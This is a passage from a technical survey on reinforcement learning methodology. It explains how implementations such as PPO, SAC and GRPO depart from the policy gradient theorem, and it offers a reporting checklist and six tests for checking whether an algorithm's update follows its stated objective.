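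The problem is subtler in the paper on ACER, which adds replay to an actor-critic method. The paper correctly calls the update with discounted advantages a "discounted approximation to the policy gradient", but then adds that several other quantities can replace the advantage "without introducing bias". This is true only relative to the approximation, which is already biased, and for one of the replacements it also requires an exact value function. Schulman and colleagues had explained in a footnote that "unbiased" is meant relative to the approximation, but the ACER paper does not include that explanation.

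"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" gives a good example of a short, accurate statement. The goal is the total reward, the problem contains no discount, and $\gamma$ is a setting of the algorithm that reduces variance but introduces bias. Explaining this takes two or three sentences, and readers then know what "unbiased" refers to in the rest of the paper.

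In the SAC paper, the problem is a citation. The appendix openly acknowledges that policy gradient methods usually leave the states undiscounted, but then states that these methods "optimize average reward", with a reference to Thomas. As explained earlier, Thomas had proved this only for natural actor-critics in tasks that never end, and only under a restrictive condition. The SAC paper drops these limits. (The double-sum objective in the same appendix is a separate problem.)

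### A claim narrowed by its own authors

The first version of the survey had a similar flaw. In it, Nota and Thomas counted three papers with erroneous claims and called the SAC statement false because of their own theorem. But that theorem covers episodic tasks and data from the current policy, while SAC learns from replayed data and its appendix is about tasks that never end. In the October 2026 revision, they say only that the citation does not support the claim in general.

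They also rewrote the abstract:

| Earlier abstract | October 2026 abstract | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The result is about the direction "approximated by most methods" | It is about the "episode-summed, on-policy update" | Replay, natural gradients and entropy bonuses all change the update |
| The direction "is not the gradient of any function" | It "need not equal the gradient of any function" | In some tasks, such as those with one-step episodes, it is a gradient |
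| Most methods "do not optimize the discounted objective" | The update "need not equal the gradient of the discounted objective" | An update can improve an objective without being its gradient |
| The "fixed point is globally pessimal" | The policy approaches the worst limit "while the parameter diverges" | No finite parameter value is a fixed point in the example |

The third change matters most because the earlier wording was too strong as a general claim. Wang and colleagues proved that tabular policies can reach the best discounted return without the outer factor.

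The revision made the theorem stronger in one respect. Read literally, the old theorem ruled out only a single function that could serve as the objective for every task, which is not very surprising. The new one gives a specific task, the two-state one above, for which no function can serve as the objective at any $\gamma$ below 1. The counterexamples were already sound, but the description of what they proved needed work.

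### What a statement should contain

An adequate statement of the gap has seven parts:

1. The objective in the theorem, including its discount factor and what ends an episode.
2. The assumptions of the theorem, and which of them hold in the experiment.
3. The expected update of the code as written.
4. The distribution of the data, meaning which policy produced them and how much weight each state gets.
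5. The quantities that the program holds fixed when it differentiates.
6. Every approximation, with what anyone knows about the size of its error.
7. The metric in the results.

It is easy to leave the distribution of the data vague. The gradient formula in the TD3 paper averages over states from a distribution $p_\pi$ that the paper doesn't define. In the earlier DDPG paper this symbol stood for the discounted state distribution, but the TD3 code draws states from a replay buffer, so a reader cannot tell whether the formula describes the algorithm. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in a few lines by specifying how the program collects and samples its data and deriving the state weights that result as the buffer grows. They also state that their results concern the expected direction and leave out sampling noise.

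*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) recommends reporting the training and evaluation discount factors separately. An agent may train with several discount factors, but every algorithm in a comparison should have the same evaluation discount, which is normally 1 for Atari games. Other settings can also make the training objective differ from the evaluation metric. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between $-1$ and 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts no more than a reward of 1 during training but counts in full in the reported score.

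### The checklist for on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, methods with the same name can compute quite different updates. Zhang ends the 2026 survey of the field with a minimum reporting checklist. For each method it asks for:

- the source of the states (the current student, replayed responses or outside data);
- the source of the feedback, such as a teacher or a program that checks answers;
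- the set of tokens on which the method compares student and teacher;
- the credit for later tokens, including any discount or baseline;
- any rule that filters or weights the feedback;
- where probability goes when training makes a token rarer;
- the route from feedback to gradient;
- the regularisation;
- the type of evidence, such as a paper, an industrial report or software documentation.

The fourth item would make a discount of 0 explicit. Zhang does not object to discounting later tokens, but wants it "named correctly", as a biased surrogate for the whole-sequence objective. In more detailed advice, the survey also recommends stating which quantities the program treats as constants. For example, if the program treats the student's responses as fixed data, the update leaves out how the student's parameters affect which texts the student goes on to write.

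Even a detail such as normalisation can decide whether the model learns anything, and the name "top-two forward KL" doesn't specify it. Suppose a method with this name minimises the forward KL divergence over the teacher's two most probable tokens. The teacher's probabilities for them, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.75 and 0.25, and the student's are 0.3 and 0.1. If the program uses the student's probabilities unchanged, training raises both. If it rescales them too, they become 0.75 and 0.25, so the two models appear to agree and the update is zero.

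The checklist covers the update and the data well. It has no entry for the assumptions behind a guarantee, the size of each error, or the metric, though elsewhere Zhang recommends reporting task scores alongside measures such as divergence from the teacher and response length.

### Bounded, vanishing or unknown

A list of approximations is much more useful if it distinguishes errors that someone has bounded, errors that vanish in some limit, and errors that nobody knows much about. The TRPO paper does part of this by listing the differences between its theory and its practical algorithm: the two changes to the KL penalty described earlier, and the theory's neglect of errors in the estimated advantages. Most papers do less, but the list does not include the missing discount on the states.

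The paper on generalised advantage estimation has a good example of the distinction. The method has two settings, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and lowering either reduces variance. Schulman and colleagues point out that $\gamma < 1$ biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient no matter how accurate the critic is, whereas $\lambda < 1$ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate.

For PPO, the results in earlier sections allow the following summary:

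| Departure from the policy gradient theorem | What is known about the error |
|---|---|
| No outer discount factor | At most a constant times $1-\gamma$ if the policy's derivatives are bounded |
| Learned critic, with $\lambda$ below 1 | Vanishes as the critic becomes exact; generally unknown for a neural network |
| Several passes over each batch | Zero at the first step, then at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved |
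| Clipping | Zero until a probability ratio leaves the clipping range; bounded afterwards, under further assumptions |
| Finite batch | Noise that shrinks as the batch grows |

A statement of the gap should give the bound as a number where possible. In a task with 1,000-step episodes, the bound on the error from the missing discount factor is uninformative at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the phrase "of order $1-\gamma$" alone would make the error sound small. An error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1 does not vanish in an experiment that keeps $\gamma$ at 0.99, so the statement should also name the limit and say how close the experiment comes to it.

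### One sentence about PPO

Consider a typical loose claim: "We maximise expected discounted return with PPO." For an ordinary experiment with a neural network, an accurate version might read:

> We train the policy with PPO and report the mean undiscounted return per episode. The advantages come from a learned critic with a discount of 0.99. The policy's loss weights every step in the batch equally, so its expected update is not, in general, the gradient of either the discounted or the undiscounted return. We collect 2,048 steps with the current policy and make ten passes over them, holding the advantages and the old action probabilities fixed. We know of no convergence guarantee for this procedure and rely on the measured scores.

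The new version drops the word "maximise" because it suggests that training reaches the best policy. Its first sentence now refers to the return reported in the results. It lists no theorem's assumptions because it does not rely on a theorem. If the researchers wanted to cite the result for tabular policies, they would have to add that it assumes exact values and, in episodic tasks, a positive probability of starting in every state. They would also have to say that it covers a simpler update than PPO's.

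Most papers do not need the whole paragraph in the main text. They can write "We train with PPO (discount 0.99 in the advantages, none on the states) and report undiscounted return," which is hardly longer than the loose claim and removes its worst ambiguity.

### Is this pedantic?

Someone whose robot has just learned to walk may reasonably not care which function the update is the gradient of. Restoring the outer discount factor hurt performance more often than it helped on ordinary robot benchmarks, and correcting the background section of the A3C paper would not change its Atari scores. Nota and Thomas themselves call omitting the factor a valid choice if a paper acknowledges it.

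A good score is evidence of how an algorithm performs on the tasks it was tested on, but to predict its performance on a different task, people rely on what they believe it optimises. PPO did well on simulated robots with ordinary rewards and badly on the same robots when the rewards changed sign partway through. Anyone who believed that PPO followed the discounted gradient would have expected it to handle the change.

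Other researchers also reuse the formulas. The ACKTR paper reused an equation that was correct in its original setting. The KL estimator $k_3$ became a standard loss for training language models, although it is unbiased only for the value of the divergence. Clarifying what "unbiased" referred to would have taken only a short note.

Unstated choices can also change the result of a comparison. Castro gives the example of whether losing a life in an Atari game ends the episode, which had a large effect on the performance of DQN, a standard algorithm for these games. Among common libraries, the option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. Turning it on also changes the objective, because rewards after the lost life no longer count towards the return that the agent learns to predict. Castro also cites a group that reported that its method, SimPLe,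 beat an older one, Rainbow, when both had little data. Later work found that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

A short statement is enough when a paper makes no claim about why the algorithm works. For example, a team that uses PPO to control a machine need only name the library and its version, list the settings and define the score. The missing factor also needs no discussion when $\gamma = 1$ or episodes last a single step, because nothing is omitted. A full statement is needed when a paper cites a convergence theorem, explains a success or failure by the objective, compares discount factors or proposes a new estimator. It is needed most when people intend to rely on the guarantee, for instance to argue that a system will stay within a safety limit.

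Publishing the code helps in all of these cases, and Castro recommends it, but it does not replace stating the gap, because code without $\gamma^t$ looks the same whether the programmer left the factor out on purpose, as in rllab, or forgot it.

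## How to test whether an algorithm follows its stated objective

Even a careful statement of the gap can be wrong, because it describes what the researchers believe their code does. Six tests can check that belief, some with a few lines of arithmetic on a toy task and others with many training runs. They check different things, so an algorithm can pass one and fail another.

### Compare the update with a finite difference

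This test needs the code that computes the update and a task small enough to list every possible episode. Run the code on each episode, weight the result by the episode's probability and add up the results. The total is the exact expected update, without sampling noise. Then calculate the stated objective at slightly different parameter values. For a small $h$, such as 0.01,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i} \approx \frac{J(\theta + h e_i) - J(\theta - h e_i)}{2h},$$

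where $e_i$ is the vector that changes only parameter $i$. The right-hand side uses only rewards and probabilities, so a mistake in deriving the policy gradient cannot affect it.

The two-state task of Nota and Thomas has only three possible episodes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, both parameters at 0 and sampled returns in place of $Q$, the update without the outer factor is:

| Actions | Probability | Update |
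|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| $a_1$, then $a_2$ | 0.25 | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| $a_1$, then $a_1$ | 0.25 | $(0.25,\ 0.5)$ |

The average update is $(0.0625, 0.125)$, which matches the earlier calculation. The discounted objective is 0.125625 at $\theta_1 = 0.01$ and 0.124375 at $\theta_1 = -0.01$, so the finite difference for $\theta_1$ is 0.0625. The finite difference for $\theta_2$ is also 0.0625, so the second component of the average update is twice as large as it should be.

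If the two vectors point in the same direction at several random parameter values, the algorithm probably follows the stated objective on this task. If they do not, a small step still improves the objective when their inner product is positive, as it is here. The inner product can be negative in other tasks that are just as small.

*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an example for code that divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, as some training code for language models does. An agent has a 10% chance of failing after 100 steps, a 10% chance of succeeding after one step, and an 80% chance of succeeding after 100 steps. The inner product of the expected update with the gradient of the success rate is about $-0.0003$. The update makes the quick success and the failure more probable and the slow success less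 probable. With these probabilities, the inner product is negative whenever the long outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

A test task can also be too small to reveal the error. Single-step episodes cannot reveal a missing outer discount, because that discount only affects later steps. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a single prompt, and ignoring clipping, GRPO's expected update is the ideal gradient times a positive factor that depends on the success rate. A test with one prompt would therefore find that the expected update has exactly the right direction. With two prompts that have different success rates, the factors differ. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt with a 1% success rate about five times the relative weight of one with a 50% success rate, which changes the direction of the total update.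 The test task should therefore contain at least two of everything the algorithm averages over, such as decisions, prompts and response lengths.

### Check the Jacobian for symmetry

If the update does not match the stated objective, it might still be the gradient of another objective. If so, its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of each component of the update with respect to each parameter) must be symmetric.

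Finite differences also work in the two-state task. Shifting $\theta_2$ by 0.01 in each direction and recomputing the first component of the update estimates one derivative. Doing the same with $\theta_1$ and the second component estimates the other. The estimates match the two unequal derivatives from the earlier proof.

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) splits the Jacobian into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part and uses the squared size of the antisymmetric part to measure how far the update is from being a gradient. At this point in the two-state task, the antisymmetric part is a third as large as the symmetric part when $\gamma = 0.5$, but 0.5% as large when $\gamma = 0.99$. Sampling noise could easily hide an asymmetry that small, which is a good reason to use exact updates.

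The full Jacobian is too large to compute for a large network, since a million parameters would give $10^{12}$ entries. A check that needs less computation uses two random directions, $u$ and $v$. It measures how the update's component along $u$ changes as the parameters move along $v$, then repeats the measurement with the directions swapped. If the Jacobian is asymmetric, the two results almost always differ when the derivatives are exact.

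If the Jacobian of an algorithm's update is asymmetric at even one point, the update is not the gradient of any objective. Showing that an objective exists requires the Jacobian to be symmetric everywhere on a region of parameters without holes. This test has already found a problem in language-model training. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), GRPO's update need not be the gradient of any function of the policy when responses are rewarded by comparison with others in their group. This happens when the comparisons contain a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

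Passing the test shows only that some objective exists. Any smooth update with a single parameter passes, including the one that leads to the worst policy. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026), which examines how rounding affects computed gradients, describes a variant whose average update is exactly the gradient of the loss without rounding. It still differs from the reference gradient for some parameters.

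### Increase the sample size

For tasks too large to enumerate, researchers can hold the policy fixed and compute the update from larger and larger batches. This reduces the noise in the update but leaves any bias, as in the experiments on KL penalties.

Because common optimisers largely ignore the length of a gradient, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure its direction instead. They approximate the average cosine between an update from $B$ trajectories and the true gradient as

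$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine for the exact expected update, and the noise scale $\nu$ is the variance for one trajectory divided by the squared length of the expected update. More data can raise the cosine to at most $c$, which is about 0.949 in the two-state task.

Suppose that a biased estimator has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, while an unbiased one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$:

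| Trajectories | Cosine, biased | Cosine, unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The biased estimator is the better choice up to about 12,000 trajectories. A comparison at one batch size would miss this.

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which compared gradient estimates from PPO and TRPO with a reference computed from ten million state-action pairs. Implementations at the time typically used about 2,000 pairs per update. With that many pairs, the estimates agreed poorly with the reference, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative, although the agents kept improving. Agreement was worse later in training and on harder tasks.

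Ilyas and colleagues moved the policy in the direction of the algorithm's actual update and measured the true reward. Late in training, steps that raised the surrogate objective often lowered the reward. With far more samples, this problem mostly disappeared for TRPO but remained for PPO, which suggests that PPO's error was not just noise.

In 2026, Wei and colleagues repeated the gradient measurements on two simulated control tasks, using a reference gradient estimated from about two million trajectories. On HalfCheetah, one of the tasks, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. From update 500 on, PPO's expected update was less well aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's at every checkpoint, because PPO relies on an imperfect critic, but PPO's update was usually less noisy. GRPO's noise scale on this task rose from 144 for episodes of 5 steps to 4,032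 for episodes of 200. In training runs with language models, PPO performed better at small batch sizes and GRPO matched it at large ones, which is consistent with the formula, but Wei and colleagues did not measure the language models' gradients.

Others have measured gradients in language models, mainly to study noise:

- *GradAlign* (2026) scores training problems by the similarity between their gradients and those of a validation set. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scores from two independent sets of responses had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.
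- *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that, for a fixed total number of responses, eight responses per prompt gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many prompts.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the noise of three methods after dividing it by the squared length of each method's average gradient, since the methods have different objectives.

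These measurements do not show whether the average update is the gradient of the stated objective. Testing that requires a reference gradient computed from an independent, correct formula. Ilyas and colleagues compute their reference by averaging the same expression they use for their small-batch estimates. If that expression lacks the outer discount factor, the reference lacks it too, and the two can agree perfectly even though both are wrong.

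The reference gradient also needs its own samples. Schwab shows that if one batch supplies both the update and the reference gradient, each successful trajectory adds the squared length of its own gradient vector to the estimated inner product. This term is never negative, so it makes the agreement look better than it is. In the three-outcome example, the estimate has the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49. Using different trajectories for the update and the reference gradient removes the bias.

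### Restore one term at a time

The tests so far concern the update at a fixed policy. Researchers can find out which departure from the theory matters in training by restoring the omitted terms one by one and training each version, as Zhang and colleagues did with the outer discount factor. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* to overturn an accepted explanation.

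A baseline normally depends only on the state. Several papers had let it depend on the action as well, and added a correction term to keep the average update unchanged:

$$\hat g = \big(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\big)\nabla\log\pi(a|s) + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\phi(s,a)],$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and $\phi$ is the baseline. The papers reported better learning and explained it by lower variance without added bias.

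Tucker and colleagues first measured how much variance such a baseline could remove. They divided the total into three parts, due to the limited number of states visited, the single action taken in each and the single continuation that follows. The baseline affects only the part due to the action. To estimate the parts, they sampled extra actions from the same state and extra continuations from the same action, and multiplied independent results instead of squaring one. (The double-sampling problem for Bellman errors has the same solution.)

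With ordinary discounted returns, most of the variance on the simulated robots Humanoid and HalfCheetah came from what happened after the action, so a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. With generalised advantage estimation, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but learned baselines gave about the same variance whether or not they depended on the action. Errors in the learned functions had a much larger effect.

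So the reported gains needed another explanation, and Tucker and colleagues found it in the published code. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the formula by its standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ in the batch but left the correction term alone. Treating $\hat\sigma$ as a constant, the average update is

$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\,g + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\Big)g_\phi,$$

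where $g$ is the intended gradient and $g_\phi$ is the average of the correction term. If $\hat\sigma = 10$, the learned baseline supplies 90% of the weight. Tucker and colleagues then divided both terms by $\hat\sigma$, which removes this bias, and ran each version ten times. The corrected method performed about as well as plain TRPO on the two robots, while the biased original beat both. The bias that the paper had ruled out was responsible for the improvement.

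A second method was reported to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Its value function was poorly trained, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline reduced the variance about as much. Its code also fitted the baseline to a batch before using it on the same batch, which biases the update. A flexible enough baseline could fit the batch perfectly, leaving no learning signal. In a third case, the code measured the variance of an estimator that neither of the compared methods used.

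Tucker and colleagues say that their experiments, like most, leave the states undiscounted, and that advantage estimation adds further bias. They use "unbiased" to mean free of any bias beyond that from these two sources.

Restoring terms one at a time can mislead, because two departures may compensate for each other, and restoring either one alone then lowers the score. Testing every combination of five departures takes 32 versions, and each needs its own tuning. The scores also show only which terms help on these tasks, not which objective the algorithm follows.

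### Build a task where the objectives disagree

If the same behaviour is best under two objectives, training an algorithm cannot show which one it follows. The two-state task therefore can't distinguish them, because choosing $a_1$ twice is best with or without discounting. A suitable task is one where the best policy for the stated objective is clearly worse under the other. For PPO, reversing the rewards partway through an episode produced such a task.

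The delay before the larger reward has to suit the discount factor. The earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps separates the discounted and undiscounted objectives at $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay must be at least 69 steps, and a longer one gives a clearer result. The experiment also needs a control task of similar length on which the objectives agree. Otherwise, an agent that fails to learn about distant rewards could look like one that prefers early ones.

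This test gives a definite answer about two candidate objectives, but the algorithm may follow neither. Because the conflict between them is artificial, the test also does not show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

### Compare behaviour with exact optimal policies

In some tasks, researchers can compute the best policy for each candidate objective and compare the agent's choices with it directly. Wu, Wang and Yao did this for a range of discount factors in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (2026).

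In one task, an agent has to identify a hidden target. It can call tools that give noisy evidence, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. Dynamic programming gives the exact optimal policy. A simpler one-step policy values each call as if the agent had to answer immediately afterwards.

Wu and colleagues trained small transformers with PPO on a reward for the progress made at each step, and varied how much later progress counted towards an earlier action. At a discount of 0, the best actions under this reward are those of the one-step policy. At a discount of 1, they are those of the optimal policy. There were ten discounts, with five training runs for each. To compare the results, Wu and colleagues selected 1,024 situations in which the two policies choose different actions by a clear margin. These are some of the results:

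| Discount | Mean return | Agreement with the optimal policy | Agreement with the one-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.711 | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 21.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.737 | 49.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.748 | 84.3% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 0.750 | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The return rises by about 5%, but the agent's behaviour in these situations changes almost completely. Someone who saw only the returns might conclude that the discount hardly mattered.

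Wu and colleagues also computed the best actions under each discounted reward, without any training. The reward favoured a suboptimal action in 58 of the 1,024 situations at a discount of 0.9, and in none at 0.95. But in a broader set of 4,096 situations, 24 such conflicts remained at 0.95, and the last disappeared only between 0.98 and 0.99. A discount that avoids conflicts in one set of situations may therefore not avoid them in another.

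The main limitation is that the method can only match the learned policy to a candidate on its list. At a discount of 0.7, the learned policy was closest to a third candidate, which looks two calls ahead. Without that candidate, the nearest match would have been the one-step policy. Wu and colleagues therefore claim only to find the closest candidate, which may not be the procedure the network uses internally. The method also needs a task that someone can solve exactly, which rules out most tasks of practical interest. Wu and colleagues did repeat part of the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read the same task as text, and the closest policy again depended on the reward.

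### Why a good benchmark score passes none of these tests

A benchmark score does not measure the direction of the update, and very different updates can lead to similar scores. Q-Prop scored best when its update was biased. Ilyas and colleagues studied agents that improved despite poor gradient estimates. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) reports that on Reacher, a simulated arm, better-performing configurations had less accurate gradient estimates.

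Even for the last test, which is also about behaviour, a score is not enough. In Wu and colleagues' task, the optimal policy averaged 0.770 on a sample of problems and the one-step policy averaged 0.716. An agent that scores between them could be imitating the optimal policy poorly or pursuing a different goal.

### What to do after a failed test

A failed gradient test shows that an update does not follow the gradient of the stated objective, but some methods depart from that gradient on purpose. Osband (2026) argues in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that the exact gradient of the expected reward is often a poor direction for long-term learning. In a task where an agent guesses the label of an image and learns only whether the guess was right, the gradient weights each image by the current probability of a correct guess. An image that the agent has a 99% chance of labeling correctly therefore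 gets 99 times the weight of one with a 1% chance, although the agent has far more to learn from the second. Osband's rule multiplies each sampled term by a factor that is larger for unlikely successes and smaller for unlikely failures. Without a baseline, this reduces the ratio from 99 to about 50.

This changes the expected update, so the finite-difference test would fail. But Osband's method reached a lower error than training with the exact policy gradient on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To check that lower noise was not the only cause, Osband compared 1 and 100 guesses per image. With 100 guesses, the method lost most of its advantage in matching the policy gradient, because that advantage came from lower noise. It kept its advantage in matching the gradient of supervised learning, which weights all images equally.

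An update that makes the policy worse at first may still lead to a better policy later. In another of Schwab's examples, return fell at first when learning used length normalisation, then recovered and overtook the return of the version without it. A local test could not have predicted this, because it covers only a small step from the current policy.

If an algorithm fails the test, researchers should therefore revise their claim about it before changing the algorithm. If the inner product of the update and the true gradient is positive on every task where they can calculate it, they can say that the update improved the objective locally on those tasks. If it is negative, they can still report good training results, but they cannot cite a theorem about gradient ascent to explain them.
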